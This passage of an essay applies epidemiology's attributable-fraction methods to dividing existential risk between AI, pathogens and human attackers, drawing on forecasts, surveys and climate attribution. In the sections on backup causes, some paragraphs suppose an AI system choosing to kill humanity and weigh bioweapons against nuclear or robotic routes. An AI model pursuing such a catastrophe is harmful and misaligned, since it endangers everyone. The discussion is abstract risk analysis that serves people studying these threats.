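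*Quantifying years of life lost in Australia* (Joshy, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) applied the preferred scheme to the years of life that Australians lost through early death from 2015 to 2017. Under this scheme, the years attributed to kidney failure roughly doubled for men and put it in the top 20 causes, a useful finding about a disease that coders seldom select. The years attributed to mental and behavioural disorders almost tripled for men. Those attributed to suicide among men fell by 35 percent, presumably because doctors and coroners often record a mental illness or drug use as contributing. The number of men who killed themselves was the same, so it is hard to see why a health minister should think suicide a smaller problem.

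The figure of one half is not based on evidence. Piffaretti and colleagues call it subjective, but point out that assigning the whole death to the underlying cause is subjective too. *A new data driven method for summarising multiple cause of death data* describes the weight as "arbitrary". Trying several weights is a sensible precaution. *Educational inequalities in all-cause and cause-specific mortality among people with gout*, a Swedish study, used equal weights as well as weights of 0.5 and 0.75 for the underlying cause.

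In the imagined futures, AI's share depends on where the forecaster enters its help on the certificates for the joint catastrophes. Under the preferred scheme, AI gets all 10 of the joint catastrophes that it starts. If the forecaster enters AI's help in Part II for the 30 that people start, AI also gets half of those, or 15, and the attackers' half stays in the pandemic row. Adding AI's 35 other catastrophes gives it 35 + 10 + 15 = 60, and pandemics have 40. With a weight of 0.75 for the underlying cause, the figures are 52.5 and 47.5. If the forecaster enters AI's help as a link in Part I instead, AI has 45 and pandemics have 55, as under the single-cause rule.

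### Adding a cause to the list

Averaging over all orders requires no arbitrary weight, but the result depends on which causes are listed. In the 30 catastrophes that people start, human attackers are as necessary as AI and the pathogen. A forecaster might reasonably list them as a separate cause, which would make six orders of removal possible.

| Order of removal | AI | Pathogens | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
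| AI, pathogens, attackers | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| AI, attackers, pathogens | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Pathogens, AI, attackers | 35 | 65 | 0 |
| Pathogens, attackers, AI | 35 | 65 | 0 |
| Attackers, AI, pathogens | 45 | 25 | 30 |
| Attackers, pathogens, AI | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| **Average** | **50** | **40** | **10** |

When the forecaster names another cause that was already present, AI's share falls from 55 to 50 percent and the pathogens' share from 45 to 40 percent, even though the same 100 imagined futures end in catastrophe for the same reasons. The attributable fractions for AI and pathogens would stay at 75 and 65 percent however many other causes the forecaster added.

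Splitting a row has a similar effect. Every pandemic needs both a dangerous pathogen and its spread among people. If the original budget listed these as two causes, each would have a share of about 26 percent and AI's share would be about 48 percent. The biological share would rise from 45 percent to more than half. Someone could therefore make AI look less important just by describing pandemics in more detail.

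Health data show the same sensitivity. Rückinger and colleagues repeated their heart disease calculation after removing high blood pressure, which had an average share of 15.7 percent. The joint fraction fell by only 3.7 points, from 90.3 to 86.6 percent. The other 12 points moved to the six remaining factors. More than half of those points went to being aged 60 or over, whose share rose from 30.9 to 37.4 percent.

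In Di Maso's oral cancer data, smoking and alcohol together accounted for 81 percent of cases when they were the only causes considered. When red meat, a family history of the disease, and diets low in vegetables or fruit were added, the share attributed to all the causes together rose to 88 percent, but the combined share of smoking and alcohol dropped to 61 percent. The larger statistical model also adjusts for factors such as education and body weight, so the longer list may not explain the whole drop.

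Forecasters could limit the problem by agreeing on broad groups in advance. They might first divide the total between AI and biological causes, then divide the biological share between pathogens and attackers. AI's share would remain 55 percent however many biological causes they listed. But they would have to decide which group the attackers belong to, and if they put them in a third group, AI's share would be 50 percent again. Forecasters could settle the grouping by convention, as countries do with disease codes, but not by studying catastrophes.

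### Whether a share means anything

The strongest objection to splitting the total into shares is that causes acting together have no separate contributions to divide. Krieger borrows a comparison from the primatologist Hans Kummer, who likened asking how much of a trait comes from genes and how much from environment to asking whether a distant drumming comes from the drummer or the drum. Rothman's component-cause model leads to the same conclusion, because a catastrophe occurs only when every component of a causal pie is present.

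Krieger's examples include the County Health Rankings, an influential American website that gives social and economic factors a weight of 40 percent, health behaviours 30 percent, clinical care 20 percent and the physical environment 10 percent. The organisers chose these weights partly by consulting experts and looking at similar projects. Readers cannot work out from the weights how much healthier a county would be with better hospitals.

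She finds the error from Hogben's parable in a 2015 *Science* article by Tomasetti and Vogelstein, which attributed about two-thirds of the variation in cancer risk between tissues to chance. Weinberg and Zaykin replied that a new poison that doubled the rate of every cancer would cause half of all cases without changing the two-thirds figure.

Average attributable fractions are better than this because every term in the calculation estimates what removing a cause would do. They would reflect the new poison. But the averaging step still splits the joint cases, and Kummer's comparison fully applies to that step.

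A defender of shares can accept all of this and reply that shares are a way to divide a total fairly, not a measure of causal strength. Suppose one person owns a left glove, another owns the matching right glove, and the pair sells for £40, but neither glove would sell alone. Giving each owner £20 is fair, but it doesn't show that the left glove produced half of the value. Similarly, a forecaster can assign 20 of the 40 joint catastrophes to AI without claiming that AI was half the cause of any of them.

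The reply is valid but limited, and it makes it harder to defend why the shares should depend on the list. If the gloves could reach the market only in a third person's car, the driver would have a claim to some of the money, and the owners' shares should fall. Causes of catastrophe have no such claims, so whether attackers appear in the table depends only on what the forecaster chose to list.

People who use shares also tend to forget that the shares only follow from a rule for dividing the total. In a Norwegian survey of chronic cough, Ferguson and colleagues found average fractions of 35 percent for smoking and about 13 percent each for dust or gas at work and for living in a town or the countryside. They took this as a sign that programmes against cough should give priority to smoking. That is probably good advice, but they were treating the shares as a measure of what a programme could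 achieve.

*On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* describes a similar mistake, in which readers of tables that give each loss of health a single cause suppose that removing a cause would lower the total by exactly the figure next to it. Di Maso recommends average fractions but warns that they are not the actual amount of disease due to each factor, because they assume that the factors disappear in a random order. With only AI and pathogens on the list, removing AI prevents 75 catastrophes if pathogens remain and 35 if they have already gone, but in neither case the average of 55.

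## What decision the number serves

Chen and Lee want the shares of a disease attributed to its causes to sum to 100 percent, and Krieger argues that the shares cannot. Both can be right, because people use these numbers for different purposes. A risk budget might help someone state the total risk, rank the causes, divide money or staff, or assign blame, and only some of these uses need entries that add up to the total.

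A total has to count each catastrophe once. A forecaster can estimate it directly, add the rows for AI only, pathogens only and both, or add apportioned shares. Adding attributable fractions does not work, because it can count a catastrophe with both causes twice.

The numbers in a ranking don't have to add up to the total, but forecasters must count every cause by the same rule, and the choice of rule can reverse the order. In the imagined futures, AI ranks first, by 75 to 65, if they count how many catastrophes would not happen without each cause. It ranks second, by 45 to 55, if they count each catastrophe under the cause that started it. Anyone who calls AI the largest risk should therefore say which rule they used.

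A funder who wants to prevent as many catastrophes as possible needs to know what the next pound would achieve in each area, and no division of the total risk provides that. The money and staff given to each cause have to add up to the total available, since nobody can spend the same pound twice. The shares of risk don't have to add up in the same way, because the funder has no need to divide the money in proportion to them.

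Blame depends on what people did, knew and could have prevented, and it has no fixed total. If one person hires another to commit a murder, a court can find both fully guilty. But a victim should not be compensated twice for the same loss, so a court that orders several defendants to pay may need shares that sum to 100 percent.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked AI experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how responsible each of seven groups is for addressing each of 24 risks. The experts could give several groups high ratings for the same risk. For most risks, their median rating was 4 or 5 both for developers of general-purpose AI and for governments, regulators and standards bodies. Responsibility for addressing a risk is not quite the same as blame for it, but people can share both in this way. Saeri and colleagues think disagreements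 about responsibility are mostly about values, so a better estimate of AI's share of the risk would probably not resolve them.

### Why a list can exceed its total

If the risks on a list add up to more than the total risk, forecasters may have counted some catastrophes under two causes, as with the 40 that need both AI and a pathogen. Two other explanations are possible.

One is that several catastrophes can happen in the same century. Suppose a nuclear war and a pandemic each have a 10 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, and neither affects the other. The two chances sum to 20 percent, but both disasters happen in 1 percent of futures, so the chance of at least one is 19 percent. For any number of independent risks,

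chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each p is the probability of one risk, so each bracket is the probability of avoiding it. The product of the brackets is the probability of avoiding all of them.

The formula treats each row of Ord's table as the chance that a cause would destroy humanity's future if nothing else did so first. It gives a total of 17.8 percent, which could explain about half of the gap between the sum of his rows and his stated total.

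Real risks are often connected. If the same political tensions make both war and pandemics more likely, the two will tend to occur in the same futures, so the chance of at least one will be lower than the formula gives. Whatever the connection, that chance is at least the largest figure in any row and at most the sum of the rows.

The other explanation is that different people estimated different rows. Suppose Anna thinks AI would cause 60 percent of catastrophes and pandemics 40 percent, while Ben thinks AI would cause 20 percent and pandemics 80 percent. If Anna answers only the question about AI and Ben only the one about pandemics, the published answers are 60 and 80 percent, which sum to 140 percent even though neither Anna nor Ben believes that any catastrophe would have two causes.

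### Seven forecasts that sum to 132 percent

All three explanations could apply to Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*. Seven of its questions ask what the cause would be if a global catastrophe occurred by 2100, meaning that the world's population fell by at least 10 percent within five years. In a post on an online forum, someone added up the answers and got 132 percent.

The post dates from the end of 2021 at the earliest, when Tamay (2021) added a question about "other risks" to the *Ragnarök Question Series*. The table compares the post's figures with later ones, dated from December 2024 for Metaculus' nanotechnology question to June 2026 for its AI question.

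| Cause of the catastrophe | Answer in the forum post | Later answer | Date of later answer | Forecasters by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI failure | 34% | 25% | June 2026 | 468 |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 22% | November 2025 | 272 |
| Biotechnology | 27% | 23% | January 2025 | 220 |
| Other risks | 21% | 20.6% | October 2025 | 33 |
| Natural pandemics | 11% | 9% | October 2025 | 77 |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 6% | 10% | October 2025 | 283 |
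| Nanotechnology | 3% | 3% | December 2024 | 175 |
| **Sum** | **132%** | **112.6%** | | |

The forum author supposed that the extra 32 points might be overlap between causes, and guessed that about half of the 27 percent for biotechnology would also count as AI. Rounded to 15 points, that overlap would make up almost half of the 34 percent for AI, which the author found suspiciously high and a reason for caution.

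The sum does not support the conclusion, because the "half" was a guess. Even if all 32 points were overlap, the sum would not show which of the 21 pairs among the seven causes overlapped. The overlap between AI and biotechnology could be anywhere from zero, if nearly all the double counting involved AI and nuclear war, to 27 points, if every biotechnology catastrophe also involved AI. Biology could therefore be anything from 0 to 79 percent of AI risk.

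Overlap probably explains only some of the 32 points. A summary of Metaculus forecasts from September 2023 gives a direct probability for each of the seven kinds of catastrophe by 2100, including 6.16 percent for AI, 2.86 percent for nuclear war and 1.52 percent for biotechnology. The seven probabilities sum to 12.7 percent, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 12.2 percent. Futures with any catastrophe would then have an average of 1.04 (12.7 divided by 12.2), so overlap would explain only about 4 of the 32 points.

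Differences between forecasters may explain much more. By the 2023 figures, AI would be involved in about half of the futures with a catastrophe and biotechnology in about an eighth. The answers in the table are much closer together, and in the later column the answer for AI is only two points higher than the one for Metaculus' biotechnology question. The 2023 summary gave more weight to people with good records, which probably accounts for part of the difference. The number of people who answered also varies widely, from 33 for other risks to 468 for AI, with 272 for nuclear war, and people who worry about a danger are presumably more likely to answer questions about it.

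The fall in the total from 132 to about 113 percent is another reason not to treat the excess over 100 percent as overlap. AI has become more useful to biologists in the meantime, so the real overlap between AI and biotechnology has more likely grown than shrunk. Treating the excess as overlap would instead reduce the most they could share from 32 points to about 13.

The real overlap could also be larger than the excess, because the AI question is about a "failure-mode". If attackers asked an AI system for a pathogen and it did what they wanted, a forecaster could reasonably say that AI had not failed. A direct question would be more informative, such as "If there is a catastrophe with an engineered pathogen, how likely is it that AI was needed to cause it?"

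### Two figures of 12 percent

Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a news article about AI and pathogens, reports a 12 percent chance that AI's dangerous capabilities lead to a catastrophe by 2030 and "another 12% chance" for AI-enabled weapons. The word "another" could lead readers to add the figures and get 24 percent.

Both figures come from the survey by Saeri and colleagues, which MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran with 272 experts between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They could revise their answers after seeing what the others had answered and why. The 12 percent figures are for a scenario in which governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Without new measures, the figures are 21.5 percent for dangerous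 capabilities and 21.0 percent for weapons and cyberattacks.

These two categories overlap. The category for weapons and cyberattacks covers deliberate use of AI to cause harm. The category for dangerous capabilities covers harm from abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the cause is misuse, an accident or an AI system with the wrong goals. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues write that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon "plausibly belongs in both". The footnote fits the definitions better than their supplement does, which describes the categories as designed to be mutually exclusive.

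The chance of a catastrophe in at least one of the two categories is therefore between 12 and 24 percent. It would be 22.6 percent if the categories were independent, but they share some of the same attacks, so the true figure is probably lower. The experts could count any event that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, including a sufficiently expensive cyberattack, so the figure is not a forecast of pandemics.

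The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, even with practical mitigation, and gave five of them more than 10 percent. These chances sum to over 150 percent, which is possible because more than one catastrophe could happen within the five years. Each expert also rated only risks in their own fields. For example, 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because they did not ask the experts about that chance and the outcomes are probably correlated.

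Overlap matters less for ranking, which was the purpose of the survey, but the order is still uncertain. Without new measures, the 95 percent intervals run from 16.9 to 26.4 percent for dangerous capabilities and from 15.1 to 27.5 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, so there is no good evidence that either risk is larger. The order also depends on the question asked. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth by severity but eighth when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most.

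### Harm that money can still prevent

Epidemiologists distinguish *attributable burden*, the harm that past exposure to a cause has produced, from *avoidable burden*, the future harm that reducing exposure from now on can prevent. Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez, who led the Global Burden of Disease study, set out this distinction in 1999.

Britain banned the import and use of asbestos in 1999, but mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, still killed more than 2,000 people a year there in the early 2020s because it usually takes decades to develop. Most of those deaths are attributable to asbestos, but banning imports could no longer prevent them. Builders can still prevent some later deaths by handling the asbestos in old buildings safely.

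A risk budget covers future risk, but some of that risk may already be impossible for particular policies to reduce. Once a developer publishes an AI model that anyone can download, nobody can recall all the copies. Suppose 10 of the 30 catastrophes that people start with AI's help would use models that are already public. All 30 still need AI, so AI's attributable fraction remains 75 percent, but rules for future models could prevent at most 65 catastrophes. Preventing the other 10 would take other measures, such as better vaccines or checks on DNA orders.

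The survey's two scenarios give a rough idea of avoidable risk. The experts thought practical measures would lower the risk from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points, and the risk from competition between AI developers by about the same amount, from 16.6 to 7 percent. By their estimates, competition poses a smaller risk to begin with, but the avoidable amount is about the same.

These reductions would be a poor basis for dividing money. Each expert may have imagined different measures, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask what the measures would cost or which would work. The reductions also overlap. The 10 points for dangerous capabilities and the 9 points for weapons and cyberattacks could both include the same prevented bioweapon attack.

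### Two programmes and the same 40 catastrophes

Suppose one programme stops AI systems from designing pathogens, and another stops laboratories from making any pathogen that AI has designed. If it worked perfectly, each programme would prevent all 40 joint catastrophes by itself, and its manager could truthfully tell a funder so. But a funder who paid for both would prevent 40, not 80, and could get the same result by paying for only the cheaper one.

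Real programmes would fail some of the time. If each alone would prevent 20 of the 40 catastrophes, and their failures were unrelated, the two together would prevent 30. The managers could divide the credit equally and claim 15 each, which adds up to the correct total. But a funder who had already paid for one programme would prevent only 10 more catastrophes by paying for the other.

Suppose a programme against laboratory leaks costs the same and would prevent 15 of the 25 catastrophes that need a pathogen but no AI. Those 25 catastrophes are the smallest of the three rows, and the programme is a worse first purchase than either of the other two. But once the funder has bought one of those two, preventing leaks becomes the best use of the remaining money, because it would stop 15 more catastrophes and the other programme would stop only 10.

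### Why a large share may not deserve the next pound

Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI risk, argued in *Ajeya's Quick takes* (2025) that some people should move from AI safety to biosecurity. Cotra put existential risk at about 20 to 30 percent from AI and 1 to 3 percent from biology, but thought biosecurity was much more neglected and had more straightforward work to do.

At the middle of those ranges, AI risk is 12.5 times as large as biological risk. The move makes sense only if an extra person in biosecurity would remove a proportion of the biological risk more than 12.5 times as large as the proportion of AI risk the same person could remove. That is demanding, but it could hold for a field with few workers and several obvious projects that nobody had started. Asked whether the biological figure included catastrophes that AI helped to cause, Cotra guessed that it did. The answer matters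 to anyone adding the two risks, but much less to someone choosing a job, who needs to know what the extra work would prevent.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the size of a risk is only one consideration in choosing a cause. He also considers how easily people can reduce the risk and how neglected it is, and then how good a particular opportunity is and whether it suits the person's skills. He thought some opportunities could be a hundred times better than others. Millions of people already campaign on climate change, for instance, so he doubted that one more on the streets would make much difference.

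He called the idea of risk factors dangerous partly because it might make the field of existential risk much larger but "too diffuse", so that it lost the focus on specific, neglected problems that made it valuable. But he also thought that without the idea, people in the field could become too insular and consider each danger separately.

Attributable fractions make it easier to lose that focus, because a forecaster can keep adding risk factors to the list without making any other entry smaller. Ord attributes an estimated absolute risk of 1 in 60 to great-power war, half the 1 in 30 he estimates for engineered pandemics. But if a general peace campaign lowered the chance of such a war by a thousandth of its present level, and a vaccine project lowered the risk from engineered pandemics by a hundredth of its present level, the vaccine project would reduce total risk by 20 times as much.

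## Comparing with a world without AI

Forecasters who agree on what a number is for can still give different attributable fractions for AI, because they may compare the actual world with different alternatives. The 75 percent figure in the imagined futures assumes a world without AI, where only 25 of the 100 catastrophes remain. Nobody can choose that world any more, so a government might prefer to know how much risk would remain if AI stopped improving, or if developers took much stronger precautions.

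### Three comparison worlds

For AI frozen at today's level, suppose that 10 of the 30 human attacks would use models that are already public, as in the earlier example, and that today's AI could not cause any of the other 65 catastrophes that involve AI. For AI with strong safeguards, suppose that the safeguards would prevent 45 of the 75 catastrophes that involve AI.

| Comparison world | Catastrophes left | Fraction prevented | What a reader can learn from it |
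|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 25 | 75% | How much of the risk depends on AI |
| AI frozen at today's level | 35 | 65% | How much depends on further progress |
| AI with strong safeguards | 55 | 45% | How much the safeguards would remove |

All three fractions are correct, and two people who quote 75 and 45 percent may agree about everything that is going to happen.

The world with no AI is the hardest to describe, and climate scientists have had a similar difficulty. Allen, Pall and colleagues (2007), in *Scientific Challenges in the Attribution of Harm to Human Influence on Climate*, ask lawyers to decide what a "natural" climate is. It could be the climate before industry, though that varied too, or today's climate with only the human influence removed. They prefer the second. A volcano might have erupted in 2002 and cooled Europe the following summer, but none did, so their comparison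 world has none either. Epidemiologists do the same when they compare a smoker who exercises with non-smokers who exercise as much.

Under this rule, forecasters would remove only AI and leave everything else as they expect it to be, including laboratories, wars and the number of people who want to cause a pandemic. That makes the question clear but rather artificial. Without AI, biologists might have made slower progress, or investors might have put more money into biotechnology, and either could change the risk from pathogens.

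Comparing with a world where AI is frozen at today's level avoids this problem, but the baseline then depends on when the comparison is made. *Climate change increases heat-health risks from 2026's May and June heatwaves* (Barnes, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) uses two baselines for the heat in England and Wales. It estimates that the highest temperatures were 3 to 4°C above what they would have been without human-caused warming, and that peak temperatures in the UK are now 2 to 3°C higher than in 1976, when the country set its previous June record. The difference between the two estimates is fairly small because most of the warming has happened since 1976.

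As AI improves, a moving baseline could lower the fraction of risk attributed to further progress even if the danger stayed the same. If the public models in five years could support 20 of the 30 human attacks instead of 10, a forecaster who used them as the baseline would attribute 55 percent of the risk to further progress, down from 65.

The survey by Saeri and colleagues used a comparison like the one with safeguards. The experts estimated that practical measures would remove about 44 percent of the risk from AI's dangerous capabilities. Because AI exists in both of the survey's scenarios, this figure is not the fraction of risk due to AI.

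The standard baseline in health research is the minimum-risk level, which is zero for smoking and a healthy range for blood pressure. Researchers can find that range because they have followed people with many different blood pressures. They have no comparable data on civilisations with different amounts of AI, and the safest amount may not be zero if AI also prevents catastrophes.

### Backup causes

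Forecasters also have to decide what would have happened instead in whichever comparison world they choose. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) gives the example of a soldier whom a machine gun kills ten seconds before an artillery shell explodes in his trench. The bullet caused his death, but without it the shell might have killed him anyway. If so, the shell was a backup cause, and the day's death toll would have been the same without the bullet.

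So far, the 40 joint catastrophes have had no backup causes. Now suppose that in 8 of the 10 that AI starts, the AI system would have used some other means if it could not have used a pathogen. Removing pathogens then leaves 43 catastrophes, these 8 and the 35 that never involved a pathogen, so the attributable fraction for pathogens falls from 65 to 57 percent. AI's fraction stays at 75 percent because the AI system would also have been behind the other means.

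Human attackers may also be skilled enough to succeed without AI. If 10 of the 30 attacks would have succeeded anyway, removing AI leaves those 10 and the 25 that never involved it, so AI's fraction falls from 75 to 65 percent.

| What the catastrophe strictly needs | Without backup causes | With backup causes |
|---|---|---|
| AI, but not a pathogen | 35 | 43 |
| A pathogen, but not AI | 25 | 35 |
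| Both | 40 | 22 |
| **Total** | **100** | **100** |

AI and a pathogen still both contribute to 40 catastrophes, so a record of contributing causes would not change. But the two attributable fractions now sum to 122 percent instead of 140.

Backup causes can even bring the sum below 100 percent. In one possible future, an AI system destroys civilisation without using a pathogen, one day before attackers who never used AI would have released an equally destructive one. Removing AI alone or pathogens alone would not prevent the catastrophe, so this future adds nothing to either fraction. It still counts towards the joint fraction, because removing both would prevent it.

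Whether 8 out of 10 is a reasonable guess depends largely on how capable the AI system is. In a reply to the forum post that added up Metaculus' forecasts, one person argued that people are vulnerable in so many ways that blocking one method of attack would hardly matter. They wrote that the "specific method isn't really a limiting factor" for a superintelligent AI that wanted to kill everyone. Another commenter asked which attack could be more successful than releasing bioweapons and then going after the survivors.

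There is a good case that biology is the most likely route. A pathogen spreads by itself, takes little material to make, and leaves power stations and data centres intact. To use nuclear weapons, an AI system would have to get past their guards, and to use robots it would first need factories. But these are reasons to think biology is the easiest route, and although an AI system barely able to cause a catastrophe might have no other, a much more capable one could take the second easiest.

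In the example, this dispute can only move the fraction for pathogens between 55 percent, if all 10 AI systems have another means, and 65 percent, if none of them do. It would matter much more in a budget where AI systems started most of the pandemics. Vaccines and checks on DNA orders would then defend well against weaker systems but poorly against the strongest.

The same forum participant thought that misusing AI to make bioweapons was not an existential risk in the near term, because making a weapon much worse than natural diseases is harder than people assume. Someone who agreed would lower both the number of human attacks (30) and the number that would have succeeded without AI (10), so AI's fraction could rise or fall.

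### Catastrophes that AI brings forward

A backup cause may also take time to produce a catastrophe. If attackers would have needed another 20 years without AI, it is unclear whether their catastrophe "would have happened anyway". Greenland and Robins address this by distinguishing excess cases from etiologic cases. An *excess case* would not have occurred by the end of the study period without the exposure. In an *etiologic case*, the exposure played a causal part, even if it only made the disease occur sooner. Every excess case is also an etiologic case, but the reverse isn't true.

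In a hypothetical example, a group of former soldiers were near a nuclear weapons test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, including 6 in the last five years. Without the radiation, 18 would have developed it over the same 20 years. Two quite different explanations fit these numbers.

| What the radiation did | Excess cases | Cases in which it played a part |
|---|---|---|
| Brought every case forward by five years | 6 of 24 (25%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
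| Caused mutations in six men and did nothing to the rest | 6 of 24 (25%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |

If the radiation brought every case forward, then without it the last 6 cases would have occurred after the 20 years ended, and the other 18 men would have become ill later but still within that period. If the radiation caused mutations, 18 men would have become ill at exactly the same time without it.

Researchers could not distinguish these explanations even with a perfect comparison group. They would learn that 18 cases should be expected without radiation, but not whether radiation had hastened those 18. A larger group would not help, because the same total fits both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would have to know how radiation causes the disease. According to *Causal models in epidemiology*, the standard methods therefore tend to underestimate, by an unknown amount, the proportion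 of cases in which an exposure played a part.

This can affect who receives compensation. A proposed American law would have paid full compensation only to patients whose disease was more likely than not due to the exposure. If a court took the excess fraction of 25 percent as that probability, none of the 24 men would receive anything, even though each of them might have lost five years of health to the radiation.

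The 10 human attacks that would have succeeded without AI raise the same question. AI may have saved those attackers years of work, in which case it played a causal part in all 30 attacks. If they instead used AI for tasks they would have finished just as quickly without it, it played a causal part in only 20. AI's attributable fraction is 65 percent in both cases, so the fraction does not show how many of the attacks AI contributed to.

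AI's excess fraction also depends on the length of the period. Greenland and Robins give the example of Americans born in 1860 who caught rabies, which killed practically everyone who developed symptoms. Rabies caused all those deaths, but its excess fraction over 120 years is zero, because all the victims would have died by then anyway. Ord's table covers the 100 years from 2020, so if AI moves an attack from 2130 to 2090, the catastrophe is an excess case in his table, but it would not be one in a table that ran to 2200. If some catastrophe was bound to happen eventually, AI's excess fraction would shrink towards zero as the period grew.

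If AI brought forward by 40 years a catastrophe that would have happened anyway, people would lose 40 years of civilisation, so the risk from AI would still matter. Where timing matters, Greenland and Robins suggest measuring it directly, for instance in expected years of life lost. They compare Tay-Sachs disease, which kills in early childhood, with Huntington's disease, whose carriers usually live well into adulthood. Both contribute to nearly all the deaths of people who have them, so counting etiologic cases does not distinguish between them. Years of life lost would show how much worse Tay-Sachs is. So would the excess fraction for deaths by the age of 20, which is close to 100 percent for Tay-Sachs and close to zero for Huntington's. A risk budget could likewise report how much sooner AI makes a catastrophe likely, alongside AI's fraction for the century.

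### Pandemics that AI prevents

In the example, AI only causes catastrophes. Real AI might also prevent some, by helping scientists notice an outbreak early or design a vaccine in days. The forum participant who doubted that the method matters also pointed out that AI that speeds up work on bioweapons speeds up many defences against them.

In the version without backup causes, suppose that AI prevents 15 pandemics in futures outside the 100, and that each would otherwise have been an existential catastrophe.

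| World | Existential catastrophes |
|---|---|
| AI as forecasters expect it | 100 |
| No AI | 40 |
| AI that prevents pandemics and causes no catastrophes | 25 |

AI's gross effect is 75 catastrophes, but its net effect is 60, because it prevents 15 pandemics that would occur in a world without AI. The attributable fraction measured against no AI falls from 75 to 60 percent, even though AI still causes the same 75 catastrophes.

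The minimum-risk level in this version is the world in the last row, so AI is more like blood pressure than smoking. Measured against that world, the fraction is again 75 percent. The net figure of 60 percent is the right one for deciding whether humanity would be safer without AI, but the 75 percent figure is more useful for designing safeguards, because a well-designed safeguard would stop the attacks without hindering the vaccine research.

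Comparing totals gives only AI's net effect. Webster's *Relative risks, the probability of necessity, and attributable fractions* explains how to get from an attributable fraction to the probability that a case would not have occurred without the exposure. This step requires that the exposure never prevents the disease. That condition fails here because AI prevents 15 pandemics. Of the 100 catastrophes that occur with AI, 75 would not have occurred without it, but the totals of 100 with AI and 40 without it give an attributable fraction of 60 percent. If AI prevented 75 pandemics instead of 15, the totals would be equal and its attributable fraction would be zero, although it would still have caused 75 catastrophes.

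Forecasters can avoid this by estimating harm and prevention separately. Greenland and Robins treat a preventive factor as one whose absence is a cause, so a missing vaccine would be a cause of the 15 extra pandemics. In the example, AI prevents 15 of the 40 pandemics that would happen without it, or 37.5 percent. A budget showing this figure next to the 75 catastrophes AI causes would be more informative than one showing only the difference.

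### A fraction for something that happens once

With 1,000 imagined futures, fractions are easy to interpret. The real world will have one future, with at most one existential catastrophe. Doll could count thousands of lung cancer deaths before attributing 83 percent of them to smoking, but it is less clear what attributing 75 percent of a single event to AI would mean.

Climate scientists borrowed the attributable fraction from epidemiology for single events of this kind. Allen (2003), in *Liability for climate change*, proposed the approach, and the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gives the formula as

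fraction of attributable risk = 1 − P₀ ÷ P₁

where P₁ is the probability of an event, such as a heatwave, with human influence on the climate and P₀ is its probability without that influence. This is the epidemiologists' formula with probabilities in place of numbers of cases.

The formula divides the risk of the event, not the event itself. Allen and colleagues compare this to a die loaded to double the odds of a six. If it comes up six, it makes sense to attribute some of the risk of that six to the loading, but it would be silly to attribute three of the six dots to the loading and three to chance. Similarly, a fraction of 75 percent for AI would mean that the catastrophe would have been a quarter as likely without AI, not that AI had killed three-quarters of the victims.

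In Ord's table, for example, the total risk is 1 in 6, and subtracting his 1 in 10 for AI leaves 1 in 15. The fraction of attributable risk is then 1 − (1/15 ÷ 1/6), or 60 percent. This assumes that every other row would stay the same without AI. The fraction would be higher if his pandemic row includes risk from AI-made pathogens, and lower if other causes would have led to some of the same catastrophes without AI or if AI prevents some pandemics.

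The 2003 European heatwave, which may have killed as many as 35,000 people, was the first that scientists studied in this way. In *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) write that whether human influence simply caused the heatwave is an "ill-posed question", because such a summer might have occurred by chance in an unchanged climate. They instead estimated, with more than 90 percent confidence, that human influence had at least doubled the risk of such a heatwave.

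Allen and colleagues describe how the calculation works. The researchers first defined the event as a summer in southern Europe at least 1.6°C warmer than the average for 1961 to 1990. The summer of 2003 was 2.3°C warmer, but any event looks almost impossible if it is defined by its exact details. They wanted a threshold that somebody might have chosen beforehand, so they used one just above the previous record.

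Next they estimated that human influence had warmed these summers by about 0.5°C, and subtracted this from the simulated temperatures. The chance of a summer above the threshold in a given year was about 1 percent with human influence, and closer to 0.1 percent without it. In a later version of the analysis, the most likely fraction was about 85 percent, and the average over all the models that fitted the data was 75 percent.

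One strength of a risk budget is its definition of the event. Ord fixed the meaning of "existential catastrophe" before any had happened, so nobody can tailor the definition to one disaster. For the same reason, Allen and colleagues wanted climate scientists to list damaging weather events in advance.

### Deaths in a heatwave

More recent studies attribute deaths, as well as weather, to climate change. The Grantham Institute's *Summer heat deaths in 854 European cities more than tripled* (2025) attributes 16,469 deaths in the summer of 2025 to climate change, almost 70 percent of the estimated heat deaths in those cities. The comparison world is 1.3°C cooler on average.

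Barnes and colleagues did the same for two heatwaves in England and Wales in 2026. They used the relationship between temperature and deaths from 2000 to 2019 to estimate how many people the heat had killed in each small area. Then they lowered the temperatures by the warming that people had caused, about 1.5°C on average, and repeated the calculation.

| Heatwave | Estimated heat deaths | Heat deaths without human-caused warming | Fraction due to climate change |
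|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 29 May | 553 | 227 | 59% |
| 18 to 28 June | 2,183 | 1,349 | 38% |

Climate change added more deaths in June than in May but accounted for a smaller fraction of the heat deaths, because June would have been hot enough to kill many people even without the extra warming. This natural heat acted much like a backup cause.

The fraction for the June heatwave itself is far higher. In a climate model, three days as hot as those occur about once in 26 years with human influence and once in 147 years without it. Human influence therefore makes such heat 5.7 times as likely, which gives a fraction of attributable risk of 82 percent. This figure reflects how much less often such heat would occur without human influence, whereas the 38 percent is based on the assumption that the same heatwave arrives in a cooler world and kills fewer people.

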